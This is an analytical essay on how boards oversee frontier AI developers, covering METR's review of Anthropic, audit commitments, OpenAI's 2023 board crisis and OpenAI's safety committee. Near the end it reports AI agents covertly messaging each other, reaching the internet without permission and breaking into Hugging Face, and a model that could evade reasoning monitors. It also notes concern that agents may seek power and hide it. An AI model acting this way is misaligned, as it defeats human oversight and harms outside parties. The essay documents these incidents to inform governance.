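Anthropic's public statement may well have been true. As Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports, Anthropic was comparing its pace with the pace it would have had without AI, while METR's main estimate compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace. The two figures could differ somewhat without either being wrong. But the estimate was uncertain and very close to two, and the public statement gave only which side of two it fell on. A summary can soften a finding this way without its writers noticing.

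METR documented a change between a private report and a public one. Anthropic's directors may have read the private version, so the change does not show that they were misinformed. Directors at any AI company should ask for the version that still includes the ranges and doubts.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

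Letting evaluators in doesn't have to lead to this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and reported that its text notes every redaction important to its conclusions. The November work dealt with research methods that are worth more to a rival, so Anthropic's reason is plausible. But a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything embarrassing about its research.

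Directors can avoid this problem because Delaware law lets them inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. An evaluator could give the board the full findings and publish a redacted version. The board would then need at least one member who could understand the redacted parts, because no outside scientist could help with them unless the company agreed.

METR's independence also has limits. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free use of their models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests during the November work. An evaluator that wants future access has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it. METR warned in 2025 that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. If the board hired the evaluator and ordered managers to answer its questions,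 managers would have less control over what the evaluator saw.

### What governments ask of boards and auditors

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed a set of commitments with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes them as a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits. Under the fourth point, according to Sina Finance's *白宫人工智能协议* (2026), an independent board committee must oversee and receive reports from the team that runs the controls, the internal auditors and the external auditors.

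In December, the six companies agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

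Under these deadlines, a company without such a committee could let management choose the auditor a month before convening the committee that will oversee the auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act avoided this problem by making the audit committee appoint the auditor. The AI commitments are also voluntary, although *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the White House has since insisted that reporting security incidents is "not optional".

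It is also unclear who is qualified to do the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and an auditor in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) worries that firms that do the work badly will undercut those that do it well. Both work for companies that sell such assessments and would benefit from strict rules about who can do them, but accounting had the same problem, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a public board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work.

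European rules give more detail on how a company should divide the work. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable models, and its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (2025) offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, can oversee how the company handles severe risks. At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and may not also run research or product development. An internal auditor or someone in a similar role advises the overseeing body on whether the company's processes are adequate.

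The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few people are qualified.

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. A law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A board can learn from an annual audit whether the company follows its own framework, but the audit will come too late for most release decisions at a company that launches several models a year.

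### How far outside checks can replace expert directors

Outside evaluators can give a question far more time than directors can. METR's staff spent about 1,100 hours on their November assessments, assuming a forty-hour week. An outside director might give a company 250 hours a year for all board business, including accounts, pay and strategy. Reading Anthropic's 186-page August report carefully, at twenty pages an hour, would take more than nine hours.

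Paid staff who answer to the board could close some of that gap. Two or three people who have tested models could read the raw results, follow up on anything odd, and give directors a short list of questions before a vote. They would cost a frontier AI company very little. To remain useful, they would need the board to decide their pay and promotion, and perhaps they should agree not to work for management for a year or two after leaving.

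Banks seem to treat internal controls and expert directors as alternatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with a smaller share of financially experienced directors had a higher Risk Management Index, even though financial experience on the risk committee was one of the index's six measures. This describes what banks chose, but it does not show that a strong risk officer can make up for directors who don't understand the reports.

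An adviser helps only if the board can recognize good advice. Let e be the chance that directors see a flaw in a safety claim by themselves, a the chance that an adviser sees it when they don't, and t the chance that the adviser then convinces them:

P(understands) = e + (1 − e) × a × t

Suppose a is 0.7. A board of generalists might have e = 0.3 and t = 0.5, since management will dispute the adviser's view and the directors can't easily tell who is right. With one expert director, e might be 0.5 and t 0.9.

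| Board | Without an adviser | With an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| With one expert director | 0.50 | 0.82 |

With these invented numbers, a generalist board with an adviser does slightly better than a board with an expert and no adviser. But adding an adviser helps more when the board has an expert, because that board is more likely to listen when the adviser is right. If generalist directors trusted every adviser completely, t would be 1 and the expert would add less, but the adviser would in effect be making the decision.

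METR's findings would have been hard for a generalist board to use. Its team was not unanimous, and its plausible range ran from a modest acceleration to a tripling. METR found it only plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the new assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A board that heard both claims would have to work out whether they concerned the same models, date and threshold. Directors who could not do so would probably ask management to explain.

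## Why OpenAI's board lost its authority in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive, Sam Altman, but his dismissal lasted four days. Most of the evidence about it comes from people with a stake in the dispute. Some emerged in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI developer. The case went to trial in spring 2026.

### A board of six

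OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a commercial company with capped returns for investors to help pay for its research. The nonprofit's board controlled both, and its independent directors held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's dismissal. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had thought OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But that structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

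Nguyen lists the six directors who remained by autumn 2023 after a run of departures. Three were insiders: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent: McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

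Sutskever understood the technology about as well as anyone in the world, but the independent directors knew much less than he did about what went on inside the company. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley before autumn 2023, and that they seemed to have "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations.

He also said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but it was not feasible until most of the directors were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. Even then, removal required four of the six votes, so if Altman and Brockman were opposed, all of the other directors had to agree. If each of those four would vote for removal with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that all four would do so is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. On a board of nine with the same two opponents, five of the other seven votes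 would be enough, and the chance rises to 0.85. Real votes are not independent, and extra directors might have been Altman's allies. But on a board this small, the independent directors could not act without an executive's vote.

### Complaints about candor

Toner testified that the decision to fire Altman had no single cause. Fortune (2026) reports that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, and that a starting point was Sutskever confiding his concerns to Toner. McCauley described similar worries and said senior leaders had complained too.

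Toner had given examples in a 2024 interview. An online essay, *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, compares them with what Altman and OpenAI said in reply:

| Subject | Toner's account | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 | The board learned of it on Twitter | Altman: it was a low-key preview, based on a model already available for about eight months |
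| OpenAI Startup Fund | Altman did not tell the board that he owned it | OpenAI: the arrangement was temporary and gave Altman no financial interest |
| Safety processes | Altman gave the board inaccurate information several times | Altman disputes her recollection in general |
| Toner's own seat | Altman lied to other directors to push her out | Altman disputes her recollection in general |

Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without anyone informing it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. As the essay points out, Altman's silence would be clear misconduct only if the board had told him to report such launches in advance, and nobody has published such a rule.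 The complaint about safety processes is more serious, but the essay reports finding no public details about it and no evidence beyond Toner's word.

Sutskever testified in his deposition that he had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In a section on GPT-4 Turbo, a model released that November, Sutskever wrote that Altman had misled Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about a colleague's opinion on whether the model had to go through OpenAI's internal safety board. Musk's lawyer argued at trial that Altman had released the model without a safety review.

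Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked her account with the colleagues it involved. He said this had not occurred to him, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, which supports the memo. But four directors were about to dismiss Altman largely on the word of one of his deputies.

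### Trust or safety

The board that took over after Altman's return hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. Toner has also denied that a technical advance frightened the directors (Fortune, 2024).

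Other testimony connects the dismissal to safety. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe artificial general intelligence, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). McCauley said the board was losing confidence in its oversight just as the stakes for safety were about to rise.

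These accounts can all be true. Directors who don't believe what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews cannot oversee safety, even if they don't object to any particular product. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a board could not accept a false statement about a safety review even if the model turned out to be safe.

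OpenAI has not released the full WilmerHale report. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the new directors who oversaw the investigation, had reason to want the matter closed, though the old board had chosen them. O'Brien and Hadero report that Taylor told reporters the old board had acted in good faith. Business Insider reports that Toner and McCauley later criticized Altman in *The Economist* and that Taylor and Summers published a reply.

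### From dismissal to return

On November 17, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which retells the story from Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. The directors announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no example. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but expected him to stay on as president. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports three more departures, including that of the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

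McCauley testified that the directors then heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". WilmerHale found that the directors had expected their actions to reduce the company's management problems and had not foreseen that those actions might destabilize it. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and began working for Altman's return. On November 19 they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. By Sutskever's account, the directors also spoke that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over leadership of OpenAI. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were more receptive.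 The talks soon ended over practical obstacles.

OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not come back. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. In principle, a nonprofit created to benefit humanity might choose to close a dangerous company, and Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be right. But the directors had not told anyone that OpenAI was dangerous, so employees had little reason to accept the company's destruction.

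Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, then offered jobs to Altman and the whole staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026). In Hao's account, Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too, and on November 20 he wrote that he "deeply regrets" his part in the board's actions (Hetzner and Ivanova, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, 2023). He later said he had feared OpenAI would collapse after Microsoft stepped in (Hemmadi, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, 2026). He called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary" (Observer, *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*).

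Fortune (2023) reported that investors led by Microsoft pushed for Altman's return and a new board. The directors gave in on November 21. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined.

The old board kept some authority. It appointed its own successors, and Altman stayed off the board until WilmerHale had finished its work in March 2024. At trial, Altman's lawyer had him confirm that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed the new directors, according to California Insider. But Altman had earlier said on a podcast that although the board had the legal ability to fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

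### What a different board would have changed

The board had expertise in AI, since one of its members, Ilya Sutskever, was among the field's leading researchers. The dispute was also about honesty, which takes no technical training to judge. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced in "board matters". The directors had some business experience, as D'Angelo ran a company. But someone who had replaced the head of a large company before would probably have asked which employees might leave and what Microsoft would do.

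In March 2024 the new board added three people with executive experience: a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, a former general counsel of Sony and the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. A board of six or seven people may not have room for both executive and safety expertise, and OpenAI later set up a separate safety committee.

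Adding more insiders might not have given the board better information. Sutskever told the independent directors things that Altman had not, much as the theory of inside directors predicts, but he relied heavily on Murati and misread the staff. Brockman was also an insider, and he sided with Altman. The directors could have learned more by interviewing several senior employees in private, but each interview would have made a leak more likely.

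With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still have outvoted Sutskever after he changed sides. But he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and he had personally told Altman he was fired. After his reversal, employees could reasonably conclude that even Altman's accuser no longer believed in the decision. Additional independent directors would have made his vote unnecessary but would not have given the board another ally whom researchers trusted.

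No choice of directors would have removed employees' financial stake. Suppose an employee holds shares worth $1 million and thinks OpenAI has a 50% chance of collapsing without Altman but a 5% chance with him. Altman's return is then worth $450,000 to that employee, whether or not the employee thinks Altman is honest. Microsoft's offer also made the threat to leave believable, because employees would lose much less by leaving. These incentives do not prove that employees signed the letter for money. They might have signed out of loyalty or because they thought the board had treated Altman unfairly, and Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own shares. The independent directors had no shares to lose, which made it easier for them to vote against Altman but harder to appreciate how strongly employees would react.

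The effect of lacking a successor is harder to assess. Toner testified that Murati was watching where opinion was heading without realizing that she was driving it. If so, an interim chief executive who stood by the decision might have persuaded many employees to wait. Murati disagrees, and said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to restore order. A director able to run the company for several months would have given the board another option, but might have faced the same revolt.

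The board probably did the most avoidable damage to its authority by preparing poorly and explaining its decision poorly. WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Murati knew many of the complaints first-hand and Shear came from outside the company, yet both asked the board to justify its decision. A more experienced board would have been more likely to prepare an answer, but the same directors could have prepared one if they had taken more time.

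### Preparing for a confrontation

The OpenAI case suggests five preparations for a board that might have to overrule or dismiss a chief executive. The case provides evidence of what went wrong without them, but whether they would have kept the decision in place is an inference:

| Preparation | Evidence from OpenAI | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| A documented record | Both interim chief executives asked for more justification, and WilmerHale found no full inquiry | A better record would have kept their support |
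| The board's own lawyers and communications staff | The directors gave no examples in public, and heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees | Employees would have listened to the board's side |
| A ready interim leader | The first one worked for Altman's return and the second threatened to resign | Someone who had agreed in advance would have held firm |
| Allies among staff | About nine in ten employees signed the letter | Better relations beforehand would have reduced that number |
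| Steps short of dismissal | The next board adopted several new controls while keeping Altman | Such controls would have worked for the old board |

A board should start recording its dealings with the chief executive long before it needs the record. It could give the chief executive a written list of what to report in advance, such as product launches, exceptions to safety reviews and outside financial interests. Directors could log what they asked, what the chief executive answered and what later proved true. If OpenAI's board had required notice of new products, its complaint about the ChatGPT launch would have been about a broken rule instead of differing expectations.

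A routine log also makes it easier for a board to investigate thoroughly in secret, because directors who already have a record need less time for the final checks. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email and did not show it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about him "disappear". That fear may have been reasonable, but secrecy kept the directors from testing the evidence. WilmerHale's investigation took about three months, and no board could hide an inquiry of that size from its subject.

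WilmerHale interviewed outside advisers to OpenAI's old board, so having advisers is not enough by itself. A company's own lawyers and press officers normally answer to the chief executive, so an AI company's board could have the right, as American audit committees already do, to hire advisers at the company's expense. It could use that right to hire a communications specialist as well as a lawyer. Together they could draft an explanation of its decision, with two or three examples that do not expose the employees who supplied them. The board could send it to staff and major investors within minutes of the vote.

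The interim leader should see the evidence and agree to the conditions of the job before the directors vote. Sutskever said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", but she testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive. The directors therefore needed her explicit commitment to the plan, not just her criticisms of Altman.

Even an orderly handover may not last at a company that depends on its founder. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026, and the chief financial officer took over immediately while the board looked for a successor. By November 23 the company had reinstated Huang, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Jensen Huang was reinstated at Nvidia. What happened to other ousted CEOs?* (2026). The comparison with OpenAI is loose because Huang resigned, whereas OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman.

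Directors could meet senior researchers and safety staff several times a year without the chief executive present, so that employees know who they are. They can't build these relationships in the week before a dismissal. The meetings would also show directors how much loyalty the chief executive commands. The board needs to know before it votes on a dismissal if nearly all employees would leave.

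OpenAI's board could have taken several steps short of dismissing Altman. It could have tightened the policy on conflicts of interest and created an anonymous hotline for employees, as the next board did. A board could also hold a release until it has seen the safety review, put the chief executive on leave during an inquiry, or agree that nobody will try to replace a director until the inquiry ends. That agreement might have helped at OpenAI, where Toner believed Altman was working to remove her and Sutskever said he had supported her removal at one point.

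These steps have a weakness if the complaint is dishonesty. A chief executive who misleads the board about safety reviews could also mislead it about compliance with new rules, and would now know that the directors were suspicious. But if the chief executive then breaks a written order, the board has a specific violation to show to employees and investors. Holding back one model is also a smaller sacrifice for employees than losing their leader, although a long delay could threaten the value of their shares too if the company needs money.

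## A committee that can halt a release: OpenAI since 2024

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, can now hold back a model. It began in 2024 as an advisory body that included Sam Altman. It gained its current status in October 2025, when OpenAI needed two attorneys general to accept its new corporate structure.

### From advisory body to independent committee

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. It appointed four directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone joined in June. Five senior employees also served, including the chief scientist and the head of security. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

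Six of the ten members worked for the company. They knew its models well, but they were reviewing their own work, and five of them worked under the sixth.

That September, the board made the committee independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists its members as Zico Kolter, the chair, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman, Taylor and the employees had left the committee. Management would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were met. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with safety staff, which would make up for some of the knowledge it lost when the employees left.

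### The members and what they know

Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, bringing the announced membership to five:

| Member | Main expertise | Seat on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Machine learning | Observer |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment and model evaluations | Observer |
| Paul Nakasone | Cyber security | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Running a software company | Director |
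| Nicole Seligman | Law | Director |

OpenAI's safety framework covers three kinds of dangerous capability: cyberattacks, AI that improves itself, and biological and chemical weapons. Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command, is well placed to question claims about cyberattacks, and Kolter and Christiano can assess claims about self-improvement. None of the five committee members is known for work in biology or chemistry, so the committee probably has to rely on advisers for claims about biological and chemical weapons.

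Having two AI researchers is better than having one because each can catch the other's mistakes, and the remaining members no longer have to choose between trusting Kolter and trusting management. But the two still need a third vote to form a majority.

### What the 2025 agreements require

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a stake of about 26%, worth some $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms on safety:

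- The committee belongs to the foundation, and oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models across OpenAI.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
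- The foundation must notify the attorney general before it makes material changes to the committee's authority.

Delaware's conditions, set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), largely match.

The power to go beyond the thresholds matters because some dangers fall outside them. A chatbot that worsens users' mental health might not cross any threshold for weapons, hacking or self-improvement. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee's concerns include mental health as well as catastrophic misuse. The committee could also stop a model that stayed below every threshold because the tests were too easy.

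The rule about the mission removes an excuse for approving a risky launch, but some temptation remains because the foundation is a large shareholder and its stake pays for its charitable work. If the stake is worth $190 billion and a delay cuts the company's value by 5%, the foundation loses $9.5 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. A director could sincerely believe that protecting this money serves the mission.

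The extent of the committee's power before a release is less clear. Oversight of "model development" plainly includes training and testing. But the strongest measure named in the agreement is halting a release, which would not stop OpenAI from using a dangerous model internally. The committee might be able to stop a training run as a safeguard, but the agreement does not explicitly give it that power.

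### Intervention and approval

Ordinarily, Altman or someone he designates decides after hearing from the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions", according to OpenAI's framework. Stokel-Walker points out that having a legal right to intervene is different from using it.

The power to halt a release is also different from a right of approval. If a release requires approval, the model waits until the committee votes yes, whereas if the committee can only intervene, management may go ahead unless the committee votes no. If directors receive worrying results on a Friday and cannot meet before a Monday launch, the launch waits under an approval rule but goes ahead under an intervention rule.

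The rules also treat a tied vote differently, which was possible on the four-member committee that served until September 2026. OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules, but suppose that decisions take a majority and that each member independently has a 0.6 probability, chosen only for illustration, of voting against an unsafe model. Intervening takes at least three votes, which has a probability of 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴, or 0.48. Withholding approval takes only two, which has a probability of 0.82. With five members voting, ties are impossible and the probability is 0.68 under either rule.

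Requiring approval for every release would leave the directors less time for each one. If they had 100 hours a year for reviews and OpenAI made 20 releases, they could spend five hours on each. If they reviewed only the five riskiest, they could spend 20 hours on each. A company could get most of the benefits of both approaches by requiring approval only for models that reach its High or Critical thresholds.

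OpenAI's arrangement may already be close to an approval rule. Its agreement with California calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, consistent with existing practice. The contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a release needs the committee's approval or how the contract defines safety and security. In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report, Сизов (2026) writes that the committee has the final say on releases, but that could be true whether it must approve each release or can only halt one.

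### Two boards with nearly the same directors

The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, which should make it hard for the company to ignore the committee. But in early September 2026, all of the foundation's ten directors except Kolter were also directors of the company, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that criticized the restructuring.

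With Christiano, the foundation has eleven directors, two of whom have no vote at the company. Even if a simple majority of six could remove a company director, at least four of the six would have to be people with seats on both boards. People with seats on both boards also hold three of the safety committee's five votes.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Robert Weissman, a consumer advocate quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The old board tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but it failed, so the attempt does little to answer his objection.

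Shared directors are still useful because they hear about budgets, staffing and launch plans at the company's meetings, so they don't have to rely on a briefing prepared for the foundation. To combine this knowledge with independence, the agreements keep the committee's chair, Kolter, off the company's board but let him attend all meetings of the board and its committees. He must also receive everything regularly sent to the company's directors and any other safety information they get.

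The attorneys general also wanted at least one more director to be serving only on the foundation's board within a year. OpenAI appointed Christiano about seven weeks before the deadline. The appointment satisfies Delaware's wording, but California's refers to a "current" foundation director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, including when to put the mission ahead of the business. The company's own chief compliance officer helps provide this training.

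### Christiano's position

Christiano has a vote on the foundation's board and on its safety committee. At the company he is a board observer, so he attends board meetings and sees board papers but has no vote. He can therefore hear management's commercial case for a launch before he votes on its safety. The agreement guarantees Kolter's access as committee chair but does not mention a second observer. The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's role without saying whether he can also attend the company's committee meetings.

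Christiano (2026) explained his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that rapid progress in AI could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs.

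He worries that AI systems that can do all of AI research might improve their successors very quickly. He also worries that training AI agents to get as much reward as they can, as developers currently do, might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. Much of this danger could arise inside the company before any release, where the committee's authority is least clear.

Christiano wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining the committee. He was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the risks, and thought that OpenAI could reduce them significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee meets in private, which makes it hard to judge by that standard.

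### Releases the committee has reviewed or delayed

OpenAI has said little about the committee's work on particular models. It reported in September 2024 that the committee had reviewed the launch criteria and safety results for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A year later, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held back a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

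Kolter gave more detail when he testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for an answer had delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that the committee's power is real. The informal delays in particular suggest that OpenAI normally waits for the committee to finish its review, much as it would if it needed approval. But the testimony doesn't reveal which models were delayed, for how long or why. A company may readily accept a delay of a few days, though nobody outside OpenAI knows of a case that tested whether it would accept one of several months with a rival about to launch.

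The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 would have been a demanding case. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cyber security. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with a cyberattack, compared with 59% for the previous model. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance of getting past its refusals at least once. OpenAI had other safeguards, including programs that monitor the model's reasoning and can stop it.

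But Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model revealed less incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. The company also found Astra better behaved overall. A director needed expertise to decide whether the better behavior made up for the weaker monitoring.

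OpenAI did not mention the committee in either announcement. The committee may have demanded some of the safeguards, approved the release without changes or done something in between. Christiano joined six days after the release, so he had no vote on it.

### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI's most serious safety failure of 2026 began during training and testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in May, AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal software service. They also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this in late May.

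In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service. Security staff rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed. Within days, the agents found new ways out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI discovered its models' role on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

A power to halt releases would not have prevented this, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. To prevent it, the committee would have needed to know about the early warnings and be able to stop the tests.

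It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee in May or June. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so they could not have warned the directors about it. The finding seems to have stopped well below the board of directors, as safety complaints did at Boeing.

The committee's role after the attack is better documented. OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing the review of the incident, and that management was regularly briefing it on new security controls and how much they hinder research. OpenAI also brought in outside investigators, published a technical report and paused some training. In August, the company said its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted a large run that it had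 paused on August 28. OpenAI deserves credit for these costly steps, but it has not said publicly whether the committee asked for any of them.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Part-time directors can't decide that fast, but they can check in advance that the people on call are allowed to stop an expensive run, and find out afterward whether anyone hesitated.

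Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was also slow to revise its rules. Under the 2025 framework, the company planned to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but it rated Astra Critical before doing so. By then OpenAI had announced a revision and adopted stricter safeguards, but the critics object that it devised them under pressure. The committee could have prevented this, since OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve the framework for judging launches.

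The critics also object to the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which leaves out some of the older framework's promises. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the newer framework. OpenAI (2026) responds to part of this concern by describing the older framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The promises that go furthest therefore depend more on the committee to enforce them.

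### Staff, and what outsiders cannot see

In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni said in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed the company's norms on working with outsiders.

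The letter gives their side of a disputed case, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals. Either way, what happened matters to the committee, because frightened staff are less likely to warn it.

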